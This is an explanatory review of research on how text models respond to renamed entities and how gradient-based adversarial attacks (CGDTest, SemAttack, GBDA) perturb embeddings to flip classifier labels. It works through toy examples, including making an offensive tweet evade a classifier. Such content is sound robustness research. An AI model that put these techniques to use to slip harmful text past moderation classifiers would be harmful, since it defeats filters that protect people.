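### Reading comprehension with renamed answers

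Balasubramanian and colleagues found that changing names had almost no effect on BERT's performance on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They changed the name of the person mentioned in the question up to ten times, making the same change in the passage, and BERT's F-score fell only from 82.0 to 81.9.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, instead renamed the answer consistently in the passage, the question and the answer key. They averaged the results over five random draws, so the scores reflect ordinary names rather than the worst ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that BERT answered exactly right.

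| Dataset | Original | Names from the same dataset | Names from outside lists | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

Comparing the columns helps separate two effects. Replacement names from the same dataset are familiar, but the model can no longer use what it learned about the original person or place, which lowered the score on TriviaQA by 14.4 points. Names from outside lists are also less familiar, which lowered it by another 8.6. Place names were hardest. With outside names, BERT's score on questions about places fell from 76.4 to 40.1.

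The datasets differ so much because their creators matched questions with passages in different ways. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, people marked the answer in the passage. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, software looked for passages containing the answer, with no guarantee that they supported it. A passage might mention Jack Higgins without saying that he wrote the novel in the question. Yan and colleagues suggest that models trained on such passages learn to rely on background knowledge about names.

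That is plausible, but the test passages have the same defect. Once Jack Higgins has a made-up name, a careful human reader may also be unable to answer the question, just as Pham and colleagues' volunteers could not always tell that "Adomite" was a person. Some of the 23 points lost on TriviaQA must come from questions that the renamed passage no longer answers. Checks of 30 examples per type also found faulty substitutions, including 13% of the substitutions for persons.

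An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in SQuAD 2.0 with African names. The share of exactly right answers fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points for three large models, with BERT losing the least. About half of the questions have no answer in the passage, and for these the correct output is "no answer". BERT's score fell from 79.41 to 71.50 on questions with an answer and rose from 82.25 to 87.06 on those without one. The new names seem to have made BERT return "no answer" more often.

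### Name swaps with large language models

Mathematical word problems are close to ideal for changing names. If Carla has five apples and eats two, she has three left, and the answer is the same if she is called Zainabu. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on school problems still varied when only names changed, but less than when numbers changed. Accuracy on the original problems was near the middle of the range for the new names, which suggests that changing the names lowered accuracy little on average.

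The study's better-known result, a general fall in accuracy, came from changing names and numbers together. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that test on 20 open models and found a significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of those eight models. The fall is therefore poor evidence that models depend on names.

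Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, extended the test to nine languages, with names that suit each one, and concluded that changing names alone "does not necessarily hurt performance". Their main results for names also add an irrelevant sentence to each problem, so they probably overstate the effect of names. Even so, the losses were smaller than with new numbers alone:

| Average accuracy (%) | Original | New names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers |
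|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 |

Names matter more in texts about well-known subjects. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. All nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers should change with the replacements, but only three did significantly worse on those whose answers should stay the same.

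One experiment gave three models 400 questions with fixed answers and changed only the names. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 3.78 points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. It fell by 1.33 points for the reasoning version of that model and 1.73 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but either drop could be due to chance. New numbers and dates lowered Qwen's accuracy more, by 4.45 points.

The models seldom answered with the remembered fact. When they got a reasoning question wrong in the fully invented version, their answer matched the original answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Familiar names seem to make the reasoning easier in some less direct way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not explain.

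Their preparations show how much work a clean name swap takes. A place name and the word for the place's inhabitants had to change together. Annotators also softened descriptions that fit only one person, such as "the greatest sprinter", because a model would otherwise receive an invented name that conflicts with a description of a real athlete. An attack that may change only names cannot soften these descriptions.

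Translation models may also have memorised their test sentences. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026), replacing one name lowered the BLEU score of Bloomz, a multilingual model, by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all names lowered it by 10 to 20. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama's score fell by about 5 points with one name replaced and about 10 with all replaced. The paper proposes using such falls to detect memorisation, though scores may also fall because unfamiliar names are harder to translate.

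Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect on a recent model. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, they use scenes from the famous Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace* to test whether models recognise insults that sound polite. They renamed the characters consistently in 508 questions and left the dialogue and relationships unchanged. Averaged over two sets of new names, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.91% to 58.17%.

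Since the correct answers stayed the same, Qwen3.8-Max had probably been using what it had already learned about the characters. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell only from 36.22% to 32.48%, but its original score was already fairly close to chance, which is at least 25% with three or four options. After Kang and colleagues trained the smaller model on expert interpretations of the same drama, it scored 63.39% with the original names and 64.07% with the new ones.

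## CGDTest: encoding text at fixed length and confining gradient search to the names

In *CGDTest*, Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2023) present a general tool for testing neural networks. The user specifies constraints on an input in logical notation, for example that it lies within a certain distance of an original image and gets a different label. The tool then uses gradient descent to search for such an input, repeatedly shifting the input's numbers in the direction that lowers a measure of error. They tested it mostly on images and then extended it to text, citing Mayer and colleagues for the premise that changing names often leaves a text's meaning intact.

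On text, CGDTest may change only the names. The paper's formula is easy to read backwards because it describes the locked region, R, which contains everything except the names.

(CGD stands for Constrained Gradient Descent. *Constrained Gradient Descent* is also the title of a paper about a different attack, which likewise builds its limit on changes into the error measure.)

### From text to numbers and back

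The attack on a text has seven steps:

1. NLTK, the language library, marks which words are names.
2. The program adds padding to the end of the text until it has a fixed length.
3. An encoder, Enc, turns the padded text into an array of numbers.
4. The program works out which of the numbers belong to names. All the others form the region R.
5. Gradient descent looks for a new array that matches the old one throughout R but gets a different label from the target model.
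6. A decoder, Dec, turns the new array back into text.
7. The program discards the result if the text outside the names is no longer similar to the original.

Step 5 is possible because the target model takes the array as input, not the text, so every number in the array has a gradient. Computing these gradients requires full access to the model's internals, as Pan (2023) points out in *CGDTest*, a research report by one of the tool's developers that has the same title as the paper.

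Step 7 is there because decoding is imperfect. Nagisetty and colleagues require that decoding an encoded text return the original text, Dec(Enc(x)) = x, but they acknowledge that this is not always true in practice.

The same method can keep the names fixed instead, by putting the names' numbers into R and taking the other words' numbers out. The padding should stay in R in both cases, so the new R is not the complement of the old one.

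| Numbers that belong to | CGDTest (names-only) | Regions exchanged (names-fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Names | free | locked |
| Other words | locked | free |
| Padding | locked | locked |

Nagisetty and colleagues describe no rule about what may replace a name, so the constraint would allow "Barack Obama toured the Tuesday". The search may not start from the original name, since the team's entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes starting from a random input. The paper adds that this input must already satisfy the constraints, so on text the locked numbers would presumably start at their original values and the names' numbers at random ones.

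### From logic to a loss

Gradient descent needs a quantity to lower, so CGDTest translates the user's logical statement into a "constraint loss", L. The loss is 0 if the statement is true, and otherwise it is positive. The main rules are:

L(a ≤ b) = max(a − b, 0)

L(P and Q) = L(P) + L(Q)

L(P or Q) = L(P) × L(Q)

L(a ≠ b) = η if a = b, and 0 otherwise

For example, "5 ≤ 3" has a loss of 2 and "3 ≤ 5" has a loss of 0. Since losses are never negative, a sum of two losses is 0 only if both are 0, as "and" requires, and a product is 0 if either is 0, as "or" requires. The program removes negations before it applies the rules, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a".

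Equality follows from these rules, because a = b means that a ≤ b and b ≤ a:

L(a = b) = max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0) = |a − b|

The translation uses the rules of DL2, an earlier system for training and querying neural networks, as the summary in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) shows. Nagisetty and colleagues say it uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, but *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats the two as separate logics. They differ on "or". Łukasiewicz logic adds the two truth values and caps the sum at 1, which is not equivalent to multiplying the losses, as DL2 does. The mislabelling makes no difference on text, because the constraint there uses only "and".

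That constraint is that every number in R equals its original value and that the label changes. Write x for the original array, x' for the new one and M for the target model. The constraint loss is then

C(x') = Σ |x_r − x'_r| + η × [M gives x and x' the same label]

The sum runs over every r in R. The square bracket equals 1 if the labels are the same and 0 if they differ. In the image experiments, η was 0.5.

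The second term can't guide the search. It stays at η until the label changes and then drops to 0, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This is probably why, as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* reports, the value of the constant made little difference in DL2. The guidance comes from a second loss, E, which measures how far the model is from giving the label that the attacker wants. Each step changes the array according to

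x' ← x' − α × (∇C + ∇E)

where α is a small step size and ∇ stands for the gradient. The search succeeds when C is 0 and the model gives the desired label, and it gives up at a time limit. Nagisetty and colleagues also add some noise so that the search is less likely to get stuck.

### A soft penalty compared with a hard mask

The sum in C is a soft penalty. The search can move a locked number, but doing so raises the loss. The obvious alternative is a hard mask, a list m with a 1 for every free number and a 0 for every locked one:

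x' ← x' − α × m × ∇E

Multiplying by 0 cancels every update to a locked number, so it cannot move at all.

As a toy example, suppose the encoder has six slots of two numbers each, or 12 numbers in total, and the tweet is "Dave is scum". Three slots hold words and three hold padding. "Dave" is the only name, so the two numbers in slot 1 are free and the ten numbers in slots 2 to 6 form R.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the numbers for the name, b₁ the first number for "is" and c₁ the first number for "scum". Suppose the classifier ignores the rest and computes

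score = 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.2b₁ − 1.5c₁

A tweet counts as offensive if its score is above 1.2. The attacker wants the tweet to be classified as not offensive, so the search uses the score itself as E. For simplicity, the search starts from the original tweet, with a step size of 0.1 and no noise. The table shows both methods after three steps.

| | Slot 1, "Dave" | Slot 2, "is" | Slot 3, "scum" | Slots 4–6, padding | Penalty | Score |
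|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.7) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0) each | 0 | 2.52 |
| Hard mask | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.7) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0) each | 0 | 1.02 |
| Soft penalty | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.04, 0.7) | (−0.35, 0.4) | (0, 0) each | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Both arrays get the label "not offensive". The hard mask achieved this by moving only the name. The soft penalty lowered the score further, but partly by moving two words that should have stayed fixed.

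The penalty fails on the two words in different ways. The first number for "is" starts at 0.10, then cycles through 0.08, 0.16, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.00 forever. It never returns to 0.10 because the slope of |x_r − x'_r| is as steep for a tiny deviation as for a large one, so every correction overshoots.

The penalty is too weak to hold "scum" in place. The classification loss pulls on the word's first number with a strength of 1.5, and the penalty pulls back with a strength of 1, so after ten steps the number has moved from −0.6 to 0. The penalty is most likely to fail on the words that the loss pulls hardest, which are the ones that matter most to the classifier. In an offensive tweet, those are likely to be the insults.

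Nagisetty and colleagues mention two possible remedies. One is to weight the two gradients separately. Doubling the weight of the penalty would keep "scum" close to its original position, though it would still wobble. The other is to accept any array for which C is below some small number, instead of requiring C to be exactly 0. They don't say whether the test on text used either remedy.

Neither remedy is necessary with a hard mask. Projected gradient descent, a standard method that moves the input back to the nearest permitted point after each step, would have the same effect as the mask here, because moving to that point simply resets all the locked numbers.

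The soft penalty is more useful for constraints that have no such simple correction. One of the image tests required the original label to be the model's second choice. CGDTest's total time score on that test was 143,011 seconds (lower is better), while the next best tool's was 606,400. Another test limited how far the image could be warped, and the only other tools that could be used on it were a genetic algorithm and random search. A soft penalty may also help a search pass through forbidden arrays on its way to a permitted one. Nagisetty and colleagues did not compare it with a mask on text, so whether it helped there is unknown.

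### Padding and names of different lengths

With a fixed layout, the program can find any word's numbers by arithmetic. If each slot has d numbers, slot i always holds numbers (i − 1)d + 1 to id. In the example, "scum" is in slot 3, so its numbers are the fifth and sixth. Putting the padding at the end keeps each word's position from depending on the amount of padding.

The program counts positions in the encoder's tokens, while NLTK marks words. If the encoder splits "Dave" into two tokens, the program must let the search change both and shift every later word one position later.

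Padding belongs to R because it is not a name, and keeping it locked prevents two problems. First, if padding were free, the search could turn it into words. "Dave is scum just kidding" fits into six slots and keeps all three original words, but it has a different meaning. Second, the search could change the padding's numbers too little to produce any words. The decoded text would then look the same, although the target model had received different numbers. Many models are built to ignore padding, which prevents the second problem but not the first.

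As with "UK" and "New Zealand", a longer name shifts all the later words. Suppose someone replaces "Dave" with "Mary Ann", and "Ann" has the numbers (0.8, 0.3). The penalty compares the arrays slot by slot:

| Slot | Original | With "Mary Ann" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dave | Mary | none (free) |
| 2 | is | Ann | 1.1 |
| 3 | scum | is | 1.0 |
| 4 | padding | scum | 1.0 |
| 5 and 6 | padding | padding | 0 |

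The total is 3.1, ten times the penalty for the array in which "scum" had drifted, although here only the name has changed. CGDTest therefore cannot change "Dave" to "Mary Ann", and can only replace a name with one that has the same number of tokens. It could use a shorter name if the decoder accepts a filler in the middle of a sentence, but re-encoding the finished text would then move all the later words forward.

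One could leave a few spare slots after every name for the search to fill. But the target model would then have to process fillers in the middle of sentences, and the search could put words in the slots that aren't part of any name. Nagisetty and colleagues don't discuss names of different lengths.

This limit probably excludes many of the most effective replacements. The names that fooled Dirkson and colleagues' models were mostly rare, and tokenizers tend to split rare names into more tokens.

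### When a slot belongs to one word

So far, we have assumed that each slot in the example depends on only one word. This is true for the simplest encoder, which looks up each token in a table of embeddings. With that encoder, changing "Dave" to "Mary" changes only slot 1, so locking slots 2 and 3 is the same as locking "is" and "scum".

It does not hold for contextual encodings, such as the outputs of BERT's later layers, where each token still has its own slot but the numbers in it depend on the whole text. Changing the name also changes the numbers for the unchanged words "is" and "scum".

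A language model that reads from left to right has an internal state at each token, which depends on that token and all the earlier ones. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts end in different states with probability 1, provided training starts from random parameter values. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models.

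If CGDTest used these states as its encoding, changing the first name would change the state at every later slot. The state at "is", for example, is the final state of the text "Dave is", which must differ from the final state of "Mary is". No real tweet with a different first name could then match the original throughout R, so no array that met the constraint would encode such a tweet.

Nagisetty and colleagues do not name their encoder, but they describe the target model as the last layers of BERT and say it uses about 100,000 of BERT's 110 million parameters. A single full layer of BERT has about seven million, so the target was probably a small classifier on top of BERT's output, in which case the encoding was contextual. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not cover BERT, which reads text in both directions, but BERT's outputs also depend on the surrounding words.

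A decoder might still turn such an array into a sensible tweet. Text is recoverable from BERT's contextual embeddings, according to earlier work cited in *ctELM* (2026). But the decoded tweet would have to be encoded again before the classifier could process it, and the new encoding would differ from the array the search found, including in the locked slots.

Some encoders turn a whole text into a single vector with no slots, though the vector may still contain nearly everything in the text. The best-known method of recovering the text, vec2text, makes a first guess and then repeatedly corrects it by comparing its embedding with the target. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) recounts that vec2text, in its strongest setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. The name is therefore in the vector, but no set of the vector's numbers holds only the name, so there is nothing to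 put in R.

Other encoders fall in between. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) encodes four tokens at a time as one vector, so a search that is free to change a name can also change any ordinary words in the same group of four. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) pads each text to 1,024 tokens and encodes it as 256 vectors. This meets CGDTest's requirement for a fixed length with padding, but none of the 256 vectors belongs to a particular word.

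### Why a perfect round trip is not enough

The condition Dec(Enc(x)) = x applies only to arrays encoded directly from real texts. Gradient descent produces other arrays, and the condition doesn't specify how the decoder should handle them. A decoder could recover every encoded text exactly and still change the locked words when the search changes the name.

Shao and colleagues ran into this problem while building a language model that predicts vectors instead of tokens. Their first encoder represented four tokens with only ten numbers, and the decoder recovered over 99.9% of tokens correctly. But the encoding was "exceptionally brittle", and a small change to the vector could make the decoder return unrelated text. Training an encoder only for accurate recovery does not push it to place similar texts near each other.

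Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *AURORA-LM*, measured the effect of noise directly. They trained encoders with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 numbers per position and mixed random noise into the encodings before decoding them. All four allowed almost perfect recovery until noise made up about a fifth of the mixture. Beyond that, the narrow encodings failed much sooner than the wide ones.

Pathak and colleagues' encoding reproduces text accurately and tolerates a limited amount of noise. Their better version reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens word for word. When they added random noise about as large as the encoding's own variation, the decoded text had a word similarity of 0.999 to the text decoded without noise. The similarity fell to 0.853 at one and a half times that noise level and to 0.263 at twice that level.

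They also averaged the encodings of two different texts and decoded the average. The output was often fluent, and it frequently kept the sentence structure of one text while swapping names, modifiers or actions. This failure is more worrying for CGDTest than gibberish, because a tweet still looks like a tweet after the decoder replaces a verb, and the change is only visible when compared with the original.

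Staying close to the original encoding doesn't rule out such changes. *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a generated vector can be very similar to the right one and still decode to the wrong token. Compressing BERT's contextual embeddings from 768 numbers to 256 preserved the general sense but lost some information about exact words, which led to plausible but wrong substitutions. A locked "toured" might decode to "visited".

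The locked words may also be the hardest to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token texts from the internal states of GPT-2, a small language model. For each position in turn, they used gradient descent to find an embedding that reproduced the known state, then searched its nearest neighbours for the right token. They recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 neighbours, and 97.5% when they checked up to 10,000 and doubled the number of gradient steps.

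Most errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie so close together that a tiny error is enough to select the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have more isolated embeddings, and the method recovered them more reliably. One wrong token also made the later ones harder to recover, because each state depends on the tokens before it. If CGDTest's decoder also chose the nearest embedding, the same drift would be more likely to change the locked "the" than a name.

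Nikolaou and colleagues' own method, SIPIT, avoids these errors by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the known state exactly. In Słowikowski and Majewski's comparison, it recovered all 100 texts and was about 27 times as fast as their standard setting. But it needs the state to come from a real text, and after a gradient search has altered the states, there may be no exact match.

Training can make decoders more tolerant of changes to the numbers. Shao and colleagues fixed their encoder by adding noise and hiding some of the tokens and numbers during training, and by using 128 numbers instead of ten for each group of four tokens. Accuracy then stayed above 99.9% even with considerable noise. *Cosmos* (2025) also sets some of the numbers to zero during training, so that neighbouring numbers carry overlapping information. Such training makes locked words more likely to survive small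 changes, but a search with no limit on how far it moves the name's numbers can easily make larger ones.

The locked words are certain to survive only if the method combines an embedding table, a hard mask and a decoder that treats each slot separately. With all three, the locked slots keep exactly their original embeddings, and each decodes to its original word. Pathak and colleagues' decoder, by contrast, generates each token based partly on the tokens before it, so a new name could change the words after it even if every locked number stayed the same.

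In the toy example, suppose "fine" has the embedding (−0.2, 0.4) and "Mary" has (0.4, 0.4). After three steps with the soft penalty, slot 3 is closer to "fine" than to "scum", so the array decodes to "Mary is fine". The classifier correctly labels this inoffensive, and CGDTest's final step should discard it. But Nagisetty and colleagues require only that the locked text be "similar" to the original, and they give neither a threshold nor the number of results they discarded.

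The hard mask's array decodes to "Mary is scum", which passes any such check. But it has another problem. The array had (0.3, 0.5) in slot 1, and the real embedding of "Mary" is (0.4, 0.4). With the real embedding, the score is 1.32, which is above 1.2, so the classifier correctly labels the actual tweet as offensive. The array fooled the classifier, but the tweet doesn't. To rule this out, one has to encode the decoded text again and check that the model still gets it wrong:

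M(Enc(Dec(x'))) ≠ M(x)

Nagisetty and colleagues don't say whether they made this check.

### The test on 100 tweets

Nagisetty and colleagues compared CGDTest with five attacks from the TextAttack library on 100 tweets from the TweetEval collection, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. Textfooler and pso replace words with others of similar meaning, pruthi and deepwordbug misspell words, and hotflip uses gradients to choose replacements.

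The CGDTest paper ranks the attacks by their PAR2 score, which adds up the seconds each success took and counts each failure as twice the time limit. Lower totals are better.

The time limit for the text test is not stated, but it was 600 seconds in the image tests. If the same limit applied, each failure added 1,200 seconds. CGDTest failed on 27 tweets, which would account for 32,400 of its 32,604 seconds and leave 204 seconds for its 73 successes, or about 2.8 seconds each. The last two columns of the table repeat this calculation for the other attacks.

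| Attack | Success rate | PAR2 (seconds) | Part due to failures | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 73% | 32,604 | 32,400 | 2.8 |
| pso | 74% | 33,344 | 31,200 | 29.0 |
| hotflip | 67% | 41,440 | 39,600 | 27.5 |
| pruthi | 64% | 44,495 | 43,200 | 20.2 |
| textfooler | 59% | 51,617 | 49,200 | 41.0 |
| deepwordbug | 56% | 55,222 | 52,800 | 43.2 |

The published totals are compatible with any time limit between about 384 and 604 seconds. The penalties for CGDTest's failures alone would exceed its total if the limit were longer, and deepwordbug could not have reached its total under a shorter limit even if every success had taken the full time. CGDTest's lead in speed depends heavily on the limit. At 500 seconds, CGDTest would have needed about 77 seconds per success and pso about 99.

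CGDTest's first place is not secure either. It led pso by 739 seconds, less than the penalty for one failure at the 600-second limit, so pso would have won if it had succeeded on one more tweet. With only 100 tweets, each success rate also has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test can't reliably rank the top few attacks.

If CGDTest really was ten times as fast, it is probably because it works on the array. The other attacks change the text, so they have to encode every candidate before running the target model on it, and a large encoder is slow on the ordinary processor used in the test. CGDTest runs only the small target model during its search. Avoiding these repeated encodings is an advantage of searching among encodings, but this approach also causes the decoding problems described above.

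The comparison also mixes constraints, because CGDTest may change only names and the other five have no such restriction. Nagisetty and colleagues could have added a names-only rule to the other five, since TextAttack's *The importance of constraints* builds one with the same NLTK library. They could also have swapped the two regions and run CGDTest with the names held fixed.

A success rate of 73% is surprisingly high for an attack that cannot change the insult in an offensive tweet. In Mayer and colleagues' study, replacing a name changed BERT's answer in at most about 7% of the altered sentences. CGDTest searches for the worst replacement instead of trying a single one, which may explain part of the difference, but its success rate may also be inflated. Some of the successful arrays may decode to tweets that the classifier gets right, and in others the new word may not be a name.

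NLTK's mistakes could also have raised the rate. A tweet with no marked names has no numbers that the search can change, so if the constraint held, at least 73 of the 100 tweets must have contained a word that NLTK marked as a name. Nagisetty and colleagues don't report how many did. NLTK often wrongly marks first words as names. If it did so with "Idiots" at the start of a tweet, CGDTest could have replaced the insult.

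No human judges checked whether the altered tweets still made sense or whether their correct labels had stayed the same.

The 27 failures are just as hard to interpret. Gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches a solution, so a failure does not prove that no harmful replacement exists. Pan reports that the team entered CGDTest in a competition that rewards such proofs, where the tool treated an input as safe if the lowest loss it had found was above a chosen threshold. This rule led to four wrong answers on two of the sets of image classifiers where it did best.

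## From vectors back to words: SemAttack and GBDA

CGDTest searches among arrays of numbers, and an array that fools a classifier may decode to a tweet that does not fool it. Other gradient-based attacks on text have the same problem. SemAttack and GBDA deal with it in different ways, and either could be adapted to keep names fixed.

### The rounding problem in two dimensions

Suppose a film review praises "some fine acting", and each word's embedding has only two numbers. The classifier uses only the middle word. It adds that word's two numbers and labels the review positive if the sum is above 1.

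| Word | Embedding | Sum | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | positive |
| solid | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.9 | negative |
| Tuesday | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | negative |

"Some solid acting" is still praise, so the label "negative" is wrong, and an attacker would want to find this rewrite. Gradient descent lowers the sum fastest by subtracting the same amount from both numbers.

Subtracting 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.4), which sums to 0.9, and the classifier now outputs "negative". But no word lies at that point. The nearest word is "fine", so rounding to it restores the original review and undoes the attack.

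Subtracting 0.3 gives (0.3, 0.2), where the nearest word is "Tuesday". The classifier also labels "some Tuesday acting" negative, but that text is no longer praise. The nearest word changes from "fine" to "Tuesday" when about 0.23 is subtracted. "Solid" is never the nearest word on this path, so the search misses the only useful replacement.

### How small a fooling move can be

On real models, tiny moves in the embeddings are enough to change the output. In *PerturbScore* (2023), Li, Ren and colleagues replaced up to 30 words in IMDB reviews and up to 15 in AG News articles, either at random or with TextFooler, and recorded how far BERT's output shifted. They then looked for the smallest total distance ε that the text's embeddings had to move to shift the output equally far.

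On IMDB, an ε of at most 0.2 was enough to match 90% of the random replacements and 55% of TextFooler's. The reviews average 220 words, and BERT represents each token with 768 numbers. A move of 0.2 spread evenly across a review would change each number by about 0.0005, and rounding would almost certainly restore every word.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict ε from a text and its replaced words. Kendall's rank correlation between the predicted and measured values, where 1 means the same order, was 0.70 to 0.83. The correlation was never above 0.60 for BERTScore, the Universal Sentence Encoder or a count of the changed words. This comparison favours the network, since only it was trained on examples of ε. When they trained it on AG News and tested it on IMDB, its correlation was 0.476, slightly worse than the 0.489 from counting changed words.

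PerturbScore matches word changes to embedding changes only by the size of their effect on the model. In one example, TextFooler changed five words of a news item, including "Apple" to "Mitt" and "recall" to "reminds". A small change to the embeddings can disturb BERT just as much, but it doesn't decode to "Mitt" or any other new word. PerturbScore therefore can't be used to turn vectors back into text.

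### SemAttack: rounding to a prepared list

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) prepares a short list of acceptable replacements for each word before the search starts, and rounds only to words on that list. If the list for "fine" is {fine, solid}, the point (0.3, 0.2) rounds to "solid", which is 0.40 away, rather than "fine", which is 0.42 away. "Tuesday" is closer than either but isn't on the list. The result is "some solid acting", which fools the classifier.

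The attack looks for a shift e* of the embeddings that minimises

L(e*) = ||e*|| + c × g(x')

g(x') = max(f_y(x') − max f_i(x'), −κ)

x' is the text after rounding, y is the correct label and f_y is the model's raw score for it. The inner maximum is over the wrong labels i. The first term of L keeps the shift small. The second falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's, and stops falling once the wrong label's score is κ higher. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and was 100 for Yelp reviews.

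Write S_i for the list at position i and v(w) for the embedding of word w. The rounding rule is then

x'_i = the word w in S_i with the smallest ||e_i + e*_i − v(w)||

The program alternates between a gradient step and rounding, up to 100 times, so it evaluates real text throughout the search. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a slightly shifted vector usually rounds to the same word. Presumably the program computes the gradient at the rounded words and applies it to e*, but the paper doesn't specify this.

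The lists come from three sources. One supplies misspellings, and another supplies synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words. For the third, Wang and colleagues ran BERT on up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words and stored about 2.2 million contextual embeddings. For a word in a new text, they find the 700 nearest stored embeddings and keep the words that occur more than eight times among them. "Experienced" can become "encountered" in "what I've experienced here" and "skilled" in "experienced sales rep".

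The table shows the results on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, where BERT's accuracy was 70.6% before the attack. HotFlip, included for comparison, can choose words from the whole vocabulary. The "opposite rating" column counts only cases where the attack made BERT predict the rating most opposed to the original.

| Attack on BERT, Yelp | Success, any wrong rating | Success, opposite rating | Words changed, any wrong rating |
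|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.5% | 24.0% | 14.9% |
| SemAttack, misspellings | 42.4% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 84.6% | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| SemAttack, contextual lists | 91.3% | 79.7% | 4.7% |
| SemAttack, all three | 97.6% | 93.8% | 4.3% |

The reviews average 135 words, so 4.3% is about six words. SemAttack had about 12 options per word and still did much better than HotFlip, so an attack can be strong with short lists of options if it searches them well.

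SemAttack did worse against a BERT model whose internals it couldn't see, succeeding on 67.5% of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.4% for BERT-Attack, in which BERT proposes the replacements. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to BERT-Attack's longer lists, with 48 candidates per word. Another likely reason is that SemAttack had to work on a copy trained to imitate the target, while BERT-Attack could query the target itself.

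Five people rated the language of each altered text from 1 to 5, for 100 texts per attack. SemAttack averaged 3.52, BERT-Attack 3.51, TextFooler 3.36 and HotFlip 3.34. The ratings varied so widely that SemAttack's lead over BERT-Attack is meaningless, and even its lead over HotFlip could be due to chance.

In a separate test, annotators read 50 original and 50 altered reviews and chose between the true rating and the attack's target rating. They chose correctly for 95.6% of the originals and 93.9% of the altered reviews. The choice was usually easy because the attack targeted the most opposed rating. Like the validity test for LLM-Attack, this test would rarely have revealed a changed name.

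### GBDA: searching among probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues present GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). The attack adjusts the probability of every vocabulary token at every position, rather than moving a word's embedding freely, and then draws texts from those probabilities.

The search variable is a table Θ with a row for each position and a column for each token. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a text of 50 tokens needs about 1.5 million numbers. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

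π_ij = exp(Θ_ij) / Σ_v exp(Θ_iv)

A drawn token is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. GBDA therefore feeds the model a weighted average of embeddings, Σ_j π̃_ij v(j), with weights from the Gumbel-softmax approximation:

π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

The g_ij are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the largest Θ_ij + g_ij selects each token with probability π_ij. The temperature T controls how close the weights come to a single choice.

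In the toy example, suppose the row for the middle word is 2 for "fine", 1 for "solid" and 0 for "Tuesday". Adding the random numbers 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2 gives totals of 2.1, 1.9 and −0.2. The word drawn is "fine", which has the largest total.

| Temperature | Weight of "fine" | Weight of "solid" | Weight of "Tuesday" | Sum for the averaged embedding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.97 | negative |
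| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.08 | positive |

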